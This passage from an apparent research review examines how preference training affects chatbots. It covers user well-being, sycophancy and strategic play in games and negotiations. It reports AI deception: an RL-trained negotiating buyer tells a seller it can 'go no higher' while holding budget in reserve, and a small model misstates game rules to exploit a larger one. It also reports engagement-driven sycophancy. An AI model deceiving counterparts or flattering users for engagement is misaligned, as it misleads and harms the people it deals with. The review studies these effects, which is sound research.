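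A rating from the first day would have overstated the warm versions' lasting advantage in engagement almost threefold. Waiting until the last day would have weakened the training signal, but the rating would still have favored the warm versions. Asking about helpfulness instead would have made more difference, since people never found the warm versions more helpful. For this kind of behavior, the choice of question probably matters at least as much as the timing.

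People who spent the month on personal and emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. They did no worse than a separate group who had used the chatbot only once, so Kirk and colleagues suspect a missed benefit more than direct harm. The comparison with one-time users is weaker because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one group or the other.

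Immediate mood was also a poor guide in a study of first-year university students. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that the chatbot appeared to ease negative mood, but texting with another person reduced loneliness more.

### Following advice without benefiting from it

Developers could also look at whether people use the advice they get. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) tested how informative this is by having 2,302 UK adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships with one of eight versions of the chatbot, which differed in their instructions and in whether they had personal information about the user. A control group chatted about hobbies. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later.

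By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Access to personal information raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%, and the other variations made no reliable difference. People weren't much more careful when the stakes were high, and still followed more than 60% of the most consequential advice.

Personal advice did not measurably improve well-being more than talking about hobbies did. Immediately after the conversation, people who had received personal advice felt slightly worse than the hobby group, and at the follow-up the two groups did not differ. People who followed the advice reported greater improvement than people who didn't, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to make changes both follow advice and feel better anyway.

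Every participant talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none. Good advice may also take longer than three weeks to improve well-being. Someone who books a medical test, for example, may be more anxious for a while but much better off in the end. Luettgau and colleagues relied on participants' own reports of what they had done, and they filtered out potentially harmful replies, a protection ordinary GPT-4o users wouldn't have had. Still, a developer who rewarded a model whenever people followed its advice would be rewarding persuasiveness, with no assurance that anyone benefited.

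Opinions of a chatbot also change over the first few days of use. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One version of the chatbot had summaries of the earlier conversations, another had a profile based on a survey, and a third had no personal information. How competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed depended more on repeated use than on personalization. The study had no group without a chatbot, so some of the change could have come from answering the same questions every day.

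Personalization did affect how much people disclosed and how they responded to advice. This is slightly relevant to OpenAI's suspicion about memory, since it suggests that memory can change some reactions to a chatbot without making people like it more in general. But Akbulut and colleagues didn't test whether memory makes a model more sycophantic.

### A year on Character.AI

Companies often judge a chatbot by whether people come back. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes an early system designed to make users of the companion app Chai return more often. Its reward model learned from user signals, such as how many more messages a person sent after a reply. The chatbot drafted several replies and sent the one with the highest score. The developers compared the chatbot with and without the reward model to measure the increase in retention,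 the share of users who returned, but they didn't measure whether returning was good for those users.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for talking to AI characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. It measured how intensively people used the chatbots, how much they used them for companionship and how much they disclosed to them. People who scored high on any of these measures at the start tended to score high a year later, and high scores at that point were associated with lower well-being.

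The links are small. People who used chatbots one standard deviation more intensively at the follow-up spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. One standard deviation more time in person, in turn, went with well-being about 0.14 higher. Multiplying the two gives the indirect association:

$$-0.17 \times 0.14 \approx -0.02$$

Well-being was therefore about 0.02 standard deviations lower along this path. After accounting for time with other people, the researchers found no significant direct link between chatbot use and well-being.

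The chatbots might not have caused even this small association. Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people only in the second survey, at the same time as the later chatbot use. The data would look much the same if people who had lost friends or moved to a new city turned to chatbots because they had nobody to see. The survey also doesn't show what the chatbots said or whether Character.AI changed its models during the year.

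Dropout is another problem, since 62.9% of the original participants didn't complete the second survey. Most of this dropout has a benign explanation, because about 60% of the original sample had left the recruitment platform. But the people who returned had started with lower well-being and less intensive chatbot use than those who didn't. The researchers applied a Heckman correction, which estimates each person's chance of returning from their known characteristics and adjusts the results accordingly. It can't fully correct for unmeasured differences, such as a breakup between the two surveys.

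### How much of this comes from preference training

Taken at face value, the trials show that people can approve of a chatbot in the moment without benefiting later, and that they occasionally end up somewhat worse off. The trials don't show that preference training caused the chatbots' behavior, because the researchers chose that behavior themselves. Kirk and colleagues changed a finished model's activations, and Cheng and colleagues compared sycophantic replies with critical ones.

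Both teams suspect that training on short-term preferences is a cause. Kirk and colleagues offer some indirect support. They scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behavior rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. Making their own model warmer also raised its sycophancy from 37% at the coldest setting they tested to 89% at the warmest. Selecting for warmth might therefore also increase sycophancy. But developers also choose a model's personality deliberately, through example replies and instructions, and the trend alone isn't enough to separate these causes.

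The Meta experiment by Han and colleagues is better evidence about causes. They randomly assigned users to versions that differed in how much weight training had given to hearts, so the difference in training must have caused both the extra hearts and the premature goodbyes. They didn't ask how users were doing weeks later, though. The experiment with 200 shoppers compared two kinds of training and checked the outcome, but each person made only one imaginary purchase.

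Settling the matter would take a trial that combines these designs. Researchers would train copies of one model with different amounts of immediate feedback, randomly assign people to use them for a few months, and measure something those people care about besides the chatbot. Large companies already do the training and random assignment whenever they A/B test a new reward signal.

### Collecting a second rating

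Such a trial would be easier if chatbots routinely collected ratings after the fact. Gebreegziabher and colleagues built BITE to do this. Their browser extension prompts users for a second rating when a related email arrives. It covers only conversations on nine topics that often lead to action, which it identifies with a language model. When it requests the second rating, it also requests permission to share the user's browsing history since the first, which otherwise stays on their computer.

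The extension recorded 182 conversations in its trial but obtained both ratings for fewer than half of them. People changed their relevance ratings most often, lowering 36 and raising 18. They lowered all 29 of the clarity ratings they changed, and in all 15 changes to harmfulness, they rated the reply as more harmful the second time. In interviews, participants said they had changed their minds after trying the advice or checking it against another source. One followed a recipe, needed YouTube to understand it and ended up with less food than expected. Another raised a rating after reading several papers on the subject.

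Deciding when to ask again is the hard part. BITE treats an email as related if it is on the same topic and shares enough of its vocabulary with the conversation. The measure is the Jaccard similarity,

$$J = \frac{\text{number of distinct words in both texts}}{\text{number of distinct words in either text}}$$

and it has to exceed 0.5. If a conversation contains 300 distinct words and a hotel's confirmation email contains 100, $J$ can't be higher than 100/300, or 0.33, even if every word of the email appears in the conversation. The rule will therefore miss many short confirmations, which are some of the clearest signs that a person acted on the advice. Gebreegziabher and colleagues suggest comparing meanings instead of words in later versions.

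A better matching rule would still find only outcomes that leave a trace in email, such as a canceled flight, and would usually miss a decision not to apologize. To learn how advice about a quarrel with a friend turned out, a developer would probably have to ask the user, who might still believe they had been right.

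## How preference-trained models predict and play strategic games

Strategic games are a good place to test Ankit Maloo's claim that preference training leaves models agreeable and easy for opponents to predict, as long as researchers compare a base model with its own preference-trained version. The other player responds within seconds and the software records every move and payoff, so researchers don't have to ask users weeks later how things turned out. Few studies make this comparison, and those that do use open-weight models, which anyone can download, because base versions of the leading commercial models aren't available.

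### Predicting 10,050 human decisions

The largest comparison of base and preference-trained models on strategic games concerns prediction. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tests 120 pairs of models, each consisting of a base model and a preference-trained version from the same developer, to see which of the two better predicts people's choices in four kinds of repeated game.

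| Game | What the person decides | Decisions | Base model better | Preference-trained model better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Whether to accept a proposed split of a sum that loses value each round | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | Whether to buy from a seller who profits from every sale, good product or bad | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | Whether to accept a price, reject it or deal with somebody else | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
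| Repeated matrix games | Which of two options to choose, over ten rounds | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |

The matrix games were the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one.

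Each model received the rules, the person's role and the history up to the decision. The researchers didn't have it write an answer, but read off the probabilities it gave to the possible next words. If a model gave 0.40 to "accept" and 0.45 to "reject", its predicted probability of acceptance was $0.40/0.85 = 0.47$. The researchers correlated these predictions with what people did, and the model with the higher correlation won the comparison. They dropped a pair of models from a game if either put less than 80% of its probability on the allowed answers, or if neither reached a correlation of 0.3. Base models won 213 of the remaining 235 comparisons.

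Those comparisons aren't independent, since one pair of models can count in all four games and many pairs are closely related. The reported odds against chance, more than $10^{40}$ to one, therefore overstate the evidence. But the base models' advantage is hard to doubt, because they won most comparisons in each of the seven largest model families, with records ranging from 5–3 for SmolLM to 17–0 for Llama. In bargaining, the median gap in correlation was 0.22 for the smallest models and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion parameters.

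The prompt format does not appear to explain the base models' advantage. Preference-trained models are trained with a chat template that marks who is speaking, while base models continue a text. When both models in a pair received plain text, base models won five comparisons for each one they lost. When both received the chat template, which the base models had never trained on, the ratio was 5.3 to 1. Shapira and colleagues also tried ten wordings in bargaining and negotiation, including an instruction to predict what a human would do and descriptions of the player as selfish or emotional. Across these wordings, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons.

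### Single decisions reverse the result

Preference-trained models did better when there was no history to consider. On 2,416 matrix games that people played only once, they won 57 of 71 comparisons and led in all 12 types of game. On 1,001 choices between two lotteries, which involve no opponent, they won 62 of 90.

The same reversal appears inside the repeated games:

| Game and round | Preference-trained model better | Base model better |
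|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, first round | 61 | 32 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 4 | 82 |
| Negotiation, first round | 39 | 33 |
| Negotiation, later rounds | 1 | 56 |
| Persuasion, first round | 30 | 23 |
| Persuasion, later rounds | 8 | 31 |

The first-round leads in negotiation and persuasion are small enough to be due to chance. The lead in bargaining probably isn't, and in all three games the base models pulled far ahead once the players had some history with each other. Comparing the first round with later ones is useful because they came from the same experiments, whereas the one-shot games came from a different dataset with different people and instructions.

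Shapira and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing the behavior people approve of from how they actually behave. Preference training rewards replies that raters endorse, which tend to be fair, cooperative and sensible. People facing a textbook game once are often fairly sensible too. Their choices in the one-shot games correlated at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, and the preference-trained models' predictions were closer to the equilibrium than the base models' (0.41 against 0.28). After several rounds, people also bluff, retaliate and bear grudges, so a model that predicts good behavior will be wrong more often.

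The standard solution for preference training shows how one shift can help in one case and hurt in another. Suppose raters favor accepting a reasonable offer as strongly as they favored the polite message to Priya, so that training multiplies the odds of "accept" by 9. These numbers are invented:

| Situation | People who accept | Base model's prediction | Prediction after training |
|---|---|---|---|
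| A reasonable first offer | 90% | 70% | 95% |
| The same offer after two insulting ones | 50% | 50% | 90% |

The base model's estimate for the first offer is 20 points too low, and training cuts the error to about five points. In the second case, the base model correctly accounts for spite, but training makes it stop doing so.

This account assumes that raters' judgments of what an assistant says also affect its forecasts of what a stranger will do, which they don't rate. The study didn't test that assumption. Base models still won 105 to 3 when the prompt asked directly for a prediction of human behavior, which suggests that the trained models weren't merely answering as themselves. But no one measured the ratings or traced the change to them. What the paper calls alignment usually also includes training on example answers, and that stage might be responsible. The results do rule out the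 simplest alternative, that training makes models worse at everything, because the trained models won on lotteries and one-shot games.

The data are also limited because the people in these experiments played against language models. Participants in the bargaining, persuasion and negotiation games weren't told this, and those in the matrix games knew only that the other player might be artificial. People may hold different grudges against an opponent whose messages sound entirely human. Correlation also misses some errors, since a model that overestimates every chance of acceptance by 20 percentage points gets the same score as one that gets them all right.

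### A broader test, with a different measure

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. They scored each model by $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to what the participant actually did. This measure heavily penalizes a model that is confidently wrong.

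Base models beat their trained versions in almost every comparison, though by small margins. The average gap was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. The gap has grown with newer models. In the Qwen family, it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models improved.

Binz and colleagues found the gap in every area of psychology they examined, which does not fit well with the reversal on one-shot games. The difference in scoring may explain part of this, although they found that overconfidence couldn't be the whole cause. Another possible reason is that each transcript covered an entire session, so the model could usually see a participant's earlier answers, and the trained models in the game study were bad at using that kind of history.

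Further training can improve a model's predictions of human behavior. Centaur, a model trained on people's choices in earlier experiments, predicted behavior in new tasks 0.28 standard deviations better than its starting model did. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) reports that suitably calibrated models reproduced overall patterns of human cooperation without any description of individual participants. Reproducing overall patterns is easier than predicting whether a particular buyer will walk away after an insult.

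### Good predictors can play badly

A model can predict an opponent's move and fail to use the prediction. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, found this in GPT-4, which has long since been replaced. In their version of Battle of the Sexes, when both players chose the same option, the player who preferred it earned 10 points and the other earned 7. When they chose differently, neither earned anything. The opponent alternated between GPT-4's favorite and its own, as people often do. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favorite, so the two matched in only half of the ten rounds and it earned 50 points. Alternating with the opponent would have earned it $5 \times 10 + 5 \times 7 = 85$. GPT-4 could predict the alternation well enough, and it coordinated better when the researchers asked it to state a prediction before choosing.

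In a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again with an opponent that defected in the first round and cooperated from then on. Mutual cooperation gave each player 8 points, mutual defection gave each 5, and a player who defected alone got 10 while the other got 0. GPT-4 therefore earned $9 \times 10 = 90$ points over the last nine rounds, while returning to cooperation would have earned $9 \times 8 = 72$. When the researchers told it in advance what the opponent would do, it defected in all ten rounds. It was more likely to cooperate again after a defection when they mentioned that the other player could make mistakes.

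These results don't isolate the effect of preference training, because Akata and colleagues had no base versions to compare. But GPT-4's selfish play in one game and stubborn play in the other are evidence against the idea that a preference-trained model must give in easily.

Poor prediction doesn't always lead to poor play. Suppose a seller can ask \$100, which 70% of buyers accept, or \$120, which 50% accept. The lower price earns more on average, \$70 against \$60. A model that overestimates both chances by 15 points still picks the lower price, because its estimates are \$85 and \$78. If it overestimates only the chance for the higher price, its estimates are \$70 and \$78, and it picks the higher price. So the prediction results are a reason to suspect that trained models will misjudge people in long negotiations, but only a test of play can confirm it.

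### Cooperation before and after training

*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested cooperation in seven families of open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. It compared three versions of each model: the base model, the version trained to imitate example answers, and a later version trained on preferences or other rewards. Copies of the same version played each other for 200 rounds. In one game, the public-goods game, each player either keeps a stake or puts it into a pool, which grows and is then shared equally. Everyone gains if all contribute, but each player does better by holding back.

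The table gives the share of cooperative choices when players could see the last 40 rounds, averaged over the payoffs that the researchers report.

| Game | Base | After imitation | After preference or reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a public good | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Restraint in using a shared resource | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Paying to benefit others | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Volunteering when one volunteer is enough | 76% | 47% | 40% |
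| Joining a project that needs enough members | 87% | 76% | 78% |

Training made these models much less cooperative, contrary to what the claim about agreeableness would suggest. Most of the drop came during imitation training, before the process used ratings of the models' replies.

A base model's cooperation can be less meaningful than it looks, though. In the game of paying to benefit others, base models chose to pay between 53% and 54% of the time at every payoff tested, which is close to chance. Some of the drop in cooperation after training may therefore reflect models that have learned to follow the incentives in the prompt. But in the first and third games in the table, where each contribution adds to the group's total, both trained versions also earned fewer points on average than the base models.

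Liu and colleagues found that models cooperated less when players saw the last 40 rounds of a game than when they saw only the last two. Cooperation fell by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 points after imitation training and 11 points after the final training stage. The extra 3 points after the final stage could be due to chance. A likely mechanism is that a trained model stops cooperating after its partner does, the partner sees this and keeps holding back, and neither starts cooperating again.

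In one-off public-goods choices, models that had been through the final training stage contributed about 9 percentage points more often than the imitation-only versions. In repeated play the difference disappeared (−1 point), although model families varied widely. Preference-trained models also looked best at prediction when there was only one decision to make. This pattern would make sense if raters see one generous-sounding choice at a time and never the 200 rounds that follow, but the study didn't examine the ratings, and in some other games the final stage made no clear difference to single decisions.

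In each game, a model played against a copy of itself, so changing the version changed both players. A trained model might behave quite differently with a patient human partner. In the one model family that the researchers followed through seven training stages, a round of reinforcement learning on instruction-following after RLHF raised cooperation again.

A second before-and-after comparison points the same way, with much less data. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, examined the probabilities that Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) gave to "Cooperate" and "Defect" in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The base model put almost all of the probability on cooperating. The instruction-trained version put about 39% on cooperating, and it nearly always defected in actual games. The researchers suspect that base models absorb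 a cooperative tone from human writing and that training then restrains it. The study compared only one pair of models, and its prompts lacked the chat format that the trained version is designed for.

### Trained models differ widely

Preference training doesn't have the same effect on cooperation in every model. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-off versions of the game.

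Cooperation also moved in opposite directions across model generations, rising from 8% to 57% in Google's Gemini Flash models and falling from 50% to 1.5% in OpenAI's small models. Size accounts for part of the OpenAI decline, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time. Newer models have already replaced most of these, so the rates are out of date. Still, a method that every developer uses can't by itself explain a 48-fold difference. How each developer applies the method, and what else goes into training, must matter a great deal.

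The study had no base models, so it can't separate those causes. It shows that cooperative models act differently from one another once cooperation no longer benefits them. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth and last round, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. People usually cooperate between 10% and 20% of the time in the last round.

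Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found an equally sharp split among older open models. Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) and two large Qwen2.5 models cooperated in all 50 rounds against copies of themselves, even though the prompt told them to maximize their own payoff. This unbroken cooperation disappeared when the researchers replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" with neutral labels. The models also cooperated less when they reasoned first, and Llama 3 then defected almost every time. The wording can't explain all cooperation, however, because Affonso used only neutral labels and still found high cooperation rates in some models.

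When one of the larger, cooperative models played against the defecting 8-billion-parameter Llama, it soon defected too. In *M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026), Claude Sonnet also responded to an aggressive partner's defections by defecting, but it never defected first.

Jeong also tested whether instructions would change the default. Two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in about 95% of rounds without instructions. When Jeong told one to "Win first, be aggressive, be decisive" and the other never to lose and to defend carefully, cooperation fell to about 20%, although neither instruction mentioned defection. Without instructions, Mistral 7B and EXAONE 3.5 always cooperated, but two copies of Llama 3.1 both cooperated in only 53% of rounds. Each setup had only ten matches, and Jeong had planned but not yet run a comparison of base and trained versions. But if one sentence can make a cooperative model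 aggressive, its behavior without instructions is a poor guide to how it will act when used as a negotiator.

### Concessions and bluffs

Affonso reports that, across all the models studied, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma didn't predict how much a model demanded in bargaining, so the study gives no simple ranking of models from soft to hard. In a Nash demand game, two players each name a share of a sum at the same time, and they get what they asked for only if the shares total no more than the whole sum. Claude models asked for between 32% and 41%. Two players who both ask for shares in that range leave between 18% and 36% of the sum unclaimed. OpenAI's newest models in the study asked for more than the Claude models did.

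Two agents can also agree too easily on a deal that is bad for both. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, had pairs of agents divide 100 units each of two goods. The first agent valued each unit of A at 2 points and each unit of B at 1, and the second had the opposite values. Giving all of A to the first agent and all of B to the second yields 400 points in total. Splitting both goods evenly seems fair but yields only 300, or 75% of the maximum.

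Agents based on Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Llama 4 Scout averaged 75% and 76%, respectively, when they could talk freely and made a deal. A fixed format for offers raised Scout's average to 84% but barely changed the smaller model's. The researchers mention sycophancy as a possible reason for the missed gains but say they didn't test it. A small model that overlooks the better trade would produce the same result. The study ran 30 trials per condition, included no base versions and only paired copies of the same model, so it provides little evidence about what preference training contributed.

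In an auction experiment, three agents bid for an item and the winner paid the second-highest bid, so the honest move, bidding one's true value, was also the best strategy. Llama 4 Scout, whose value was 90, bid 90 in all 30 trials. Llama 3.1 did so once and otherwise bid from 75 to 100. If the next-highest bidder offered its true value of 65, all of those bids won at a price of 65, so Llama 3.1 lost no money by misbidding.

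Bluffing also depends heavily on instructions. In Jeong's poker games, Claude Haiku 4.5 raised 21% of the time and went all in 4% of the time without instructions about style. It raised 52% of the time and went all in 37% of the time when told to bluff heavily. When told to play tight, it folded 91% of its hands before the first shared cards, up from 52%. Training therefore hadn't removed the ability to play aggressively, but these changes don't show good judgment about when to bluff. An opponent who noticed how often the model folded under the tight instructions could profit by raising with almost any hand.

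### Habits that an opponent could learn

In matching pennies, the larger models that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested chose each side about half the time, which is the right frequency, but they did so largely by alternating, a pattern an opponent can exploit. If both players alternate and start on the same side, their choices match every time, so one player wins all 50 rounds even though both chose each side equally often. In the actual games, one side gained as many as 64 points over 50 rounds against an opponent that never adjusted.

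That is a real weakness in models from 2024, but it came from failing to randomize, not from agreeableness. Opponents could also learn to expect Gemini 3 Pro's selfish switch to defection in round ten, which would give them a reason to defect in round nine.

When a model appears to reveal secrets, researchers need to check for mundane explanations. An influential negotiation benchmark counted how often agents revealed scores they were supposed to keep secret. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, reran it with more models and found that most of the leaks came from the software, which showed a model's private notes to the other players when the model left out a formatting tag. They also found that models' relative performance changed from one negotiation to the next, so a ranking from a single scenario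 may not hold in others. Models told to be greedy or obstructive did behave that way, and the negotiating group got worse results.

Public leagues test models on more demanding games. In February 2026, Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle added poker and Werewolf to their Game Arena (Kelly, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*). Werewolf is a conversation game in which villagers try to work out which of them is secretly a wolf. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led every ranking at the launch, according to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*. Newer models have since superseded them.

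Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* describes a Werewolf tournament with seven models and ten matches per pair. It scores each model separately as wolf and as villager, which is helpful because wolves have to deceive and villagers have to detect deception, and a model trained to be pleasant and trusting might be bad at only one of these.

Poker winnings give a cruder comparison. In a tournament among nine models, OpenAI's o3 finished \$36,691 ahead and Claude Sonnet 4.5 \$33,641 ahead after 3,799 hands, while Llama 4 lost its whole \$100,000, according to SweetSoftPillow's summary, *AI Poker Tournament Results*. The gap between first and second place is about 80 cents a hand, probably too small to show which of these older models was better. The much larger gap between them and Llama 4 suggests that both played better than it did.

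A league ranks models against one another, so it doesn't reveal a weakness they all share. If every preference-trained model bluffed too rarely, one of them would still finish first. The league also included no base models. Measuring how much preference training adds to exploitability would require an opponent that learns the best response to a base model from several hundred hands or negotiations, then does the same for the preference-trained version. The added exploitability would be the difference in the opponent's winnings. None of these studies ran that experiment, so the claim that training makes models easier to predict is still a conjecture. A direct test in repeated play did not support the claim that training makes models more cooperative, at least for small open models.

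## Training on results instead of ratings

A negotiation over a sale ends with a price, so a developer can train a model to negotiate better by rewarding it for the price it gets instead of using human ratings. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model this way to haggle over Amazon products. The model learned to pay much less, and it also began to bluff during training.

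### A buyer rewarded for the price

Suppose the buyer has a private budget $B$, the seller has a private cost $C$, and they agree on a price $P$. The outcome reward is

$$R = \frac{B - P}{|B - C|}$$

The buyer's reward depends on the result of the negotiation, and nobody judges the wording of the messages. The reward is 1 if the buyer pays only the seller's cost and 0 if it spends its whole budget. Failing to reach a deal also scores 0, and an offer above the budget ends the negotiation with a score of −1. When the seller's cost is higher than the buyer's budget, the buyer does best to walk away.

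One product was a cologne with a list price of \$70. The buyer's budget was \$56 and the seller's cost was \$23.24, so a buyer who paid \$30 scored $(56-30)/(56-23.24) = 0.79$.

The buyer and seller started as copies of the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but only the buyer was trained. The software intercepted any message in which the seller offered a price below cost, so the buyer couldn't earn points from the seller's mistakes. Negotiations lasted up to six rounds, and the buyer received its reward only at the end.

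The training method was group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In each step, the buyer negotiated over 64 products, eight times each. GRPO compares each score with the average for the same product:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} R_j$$

Some versions also divide by the spread of the scores. Training makes all the buyer's messages in a negotiation more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose two of eight attempts to buy the cologne end at \$30, four end at \$40 and two end without a deal. The average score is 0.44, so $A_i$ is 0.35 for the \$30 attempts, 0.05 for the \$40 attempts and −0.44 for the failures. Liu and colleagues removed the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, so nothing in the objective kept the buyer close to its original behavior.

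The buyer's behavior changed in four stages:

| Training steps | Buyer's behavior | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | Made much lower opening offers | Lower prices |
| 12–20 | Opened so low that sellers walked away | Fewest deals, and the reward stalled |
| 20–30 | Raised its opening offers slightly | More deals |
| 30–60 | Opened lower again and argued for longer | Deals about 90% of the time, at better prices |

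Liu and colleagues attribute the last stage to better persuasion. That is plausible, but the seller model never changed, so the buyer may also have learned what that model tends to accept.

Before training, the buyer opened at \$50 for the cologne and offered its entire \$56 budget on the second turn, which fits Ankit Maloo's description of preference-trained negotiators fairly well. After training, it opened at \$10, went up to \$25 and then \$30, and told the seller it could "go no higher", though it had another \$26 to spend. Hagglers often bluff about their limits, but the formula would reward a lie about a defect or a rival offer just as much.

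The table gives the average reward against different sellers. GPT-5.4, which newer models have since superseded, used its high-reasoning setting.

| Seller | Trained buyer | GPT-5.4 as buyer | Buyer before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model as in training | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Same model, told to beg | 0.70 | 0.38 | −0.02 |
| Same model, told to insult | 0.50 | 0.13 | −0.16 |
| Same model, told to refuse almost everything | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.37 |
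| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.18 | −0.27 |

The skill carried over to new opponents, but the trained buyer lost about half of its reward against GPT-5.4 and most of it against the stubborn seller. The GPT-5.4 result may be overstated. The paper gives 0.408 as both the buyer's average reward and its share of the surplus in completed deals, but a quarter of these negotiations ended without a deal and should have scored 0. If 0.408 is the share in completed deals, the average reward would be about 0.31, still higher than GPT-5.4's in the same role.

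All the sellers were language models that didn't learn from experience. A shop that dealt with this buyer every day could learn that the buyer doesn't stick to the offers it calls final.

### Opponents that learn too

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when both players in a game train on their own results. In their game Trust-and-Split, two players repeatedly divide ten coins. Each gets a private rock, paper or scissors card, and the player with the winning card values each coin at 10 points while the other values it at 1. The players exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, they split the coins in proportion to their requests.

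The best joint strategy is to reveal the cards honestly and give all the coins to whoever values them more. Each player then earns 100 points in half the rounds and nothing in the rest, an average of 50. If both always demand everything, each gets five coins, for an average of $(50+5)/2 = 27.5$. When several families of models trained against copies of themselves, with each player rewarded only for its own points, they all ended up telling the truth about their cards and then demanding all the coins.

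The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model about 17 times as large that stayed fixed. After roughly 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one, partly by misstating the rules. Holding scissors against rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more coins, and GPT-OSS accepted.

Here an opponent learned to exploit a fixed model's habits, which is close to the test missing from the comparisons of strategic play. But there was no base version of GPT-OSS to compare, so the result doesn't show that preference training caused the weakness. GPT-OSS was also running with low reasoning effort, and more reasoning might have made it harder to exploit at rock-paper-scissors.

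The remedy that Piche and colleagues propose, advantage alignment, rewards a player for returning good treatment and punishing bad treatment. A player's advantage at step $t$, written $A_t$, is how much better things went for that player than expected. Ordinary training credits player 1's action with $A^1_t$. Advantage alignment credits it with

$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k\Big)A^2_t$$

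Here $\gamma$ discounts events further in the past, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the added term, not of the drift penalty. The sum is positive if player 1 has done well recently and negative if it has done badly. Suppose an action lowers player 1's score by one point and raises player 2's by three, with $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 1$. If player 1's recent advantages add up to 2, the credit is $-1 + 0.5 \times 2 \times 3 = 2$, so training encourages the generous action. If they add up to −2, the credit is −4, and training discourages the action.

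These are the average points per round in Trust-and-Split. The "generous" players trained on the sum of both players' points.

| Players | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Generous and generous | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Generous and greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage alignment, both players | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage alignment and greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage alignment and generous | 44.9 | 37.1 |

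A player trained with advantage alignment gives up some of the gains from full cooperation but is protected from greedy opponents. It also exploits unconditionally generous opponents a little. When the researchers trained a new selfish player against a fixed model that had learned this way, the new player learned to cooperate because cheating did not increase its reward.

The method isn't yet reliable. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3, broke down. Training also requires the other player's advantages, which developers can calculate in a game but not for a real employer or car dealer.

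### Clicks as a reward

The largest test with real people comes from Meta, which used clicks to train a model that rewrites advertisements. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) assembled about 7 million pairs of past advertisements that differed only in their main text, and labeled the one with the higher click rate in each pair as the winner. They then used ordinary RLHF, with a Bradley-Terry reward model and a drift penalty, and added a penalty for length. The reward model picked the winner in new pairs only about 57% of the time.

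Even so, the click-trained model did better in a ten-week trial in 2024, which randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either this model or one trained only to imitate selected advertisements. Click rates were 6.7% higher with the click-trained model, at about 3.3% of views compared with 3.1% ($p = 0.03$). Advertisers using it also created 18.5% more versions of their text. However, the comparison model wasn't trained on human ratings, so the trial doesn't show that training on clicks works better than training on ratings.

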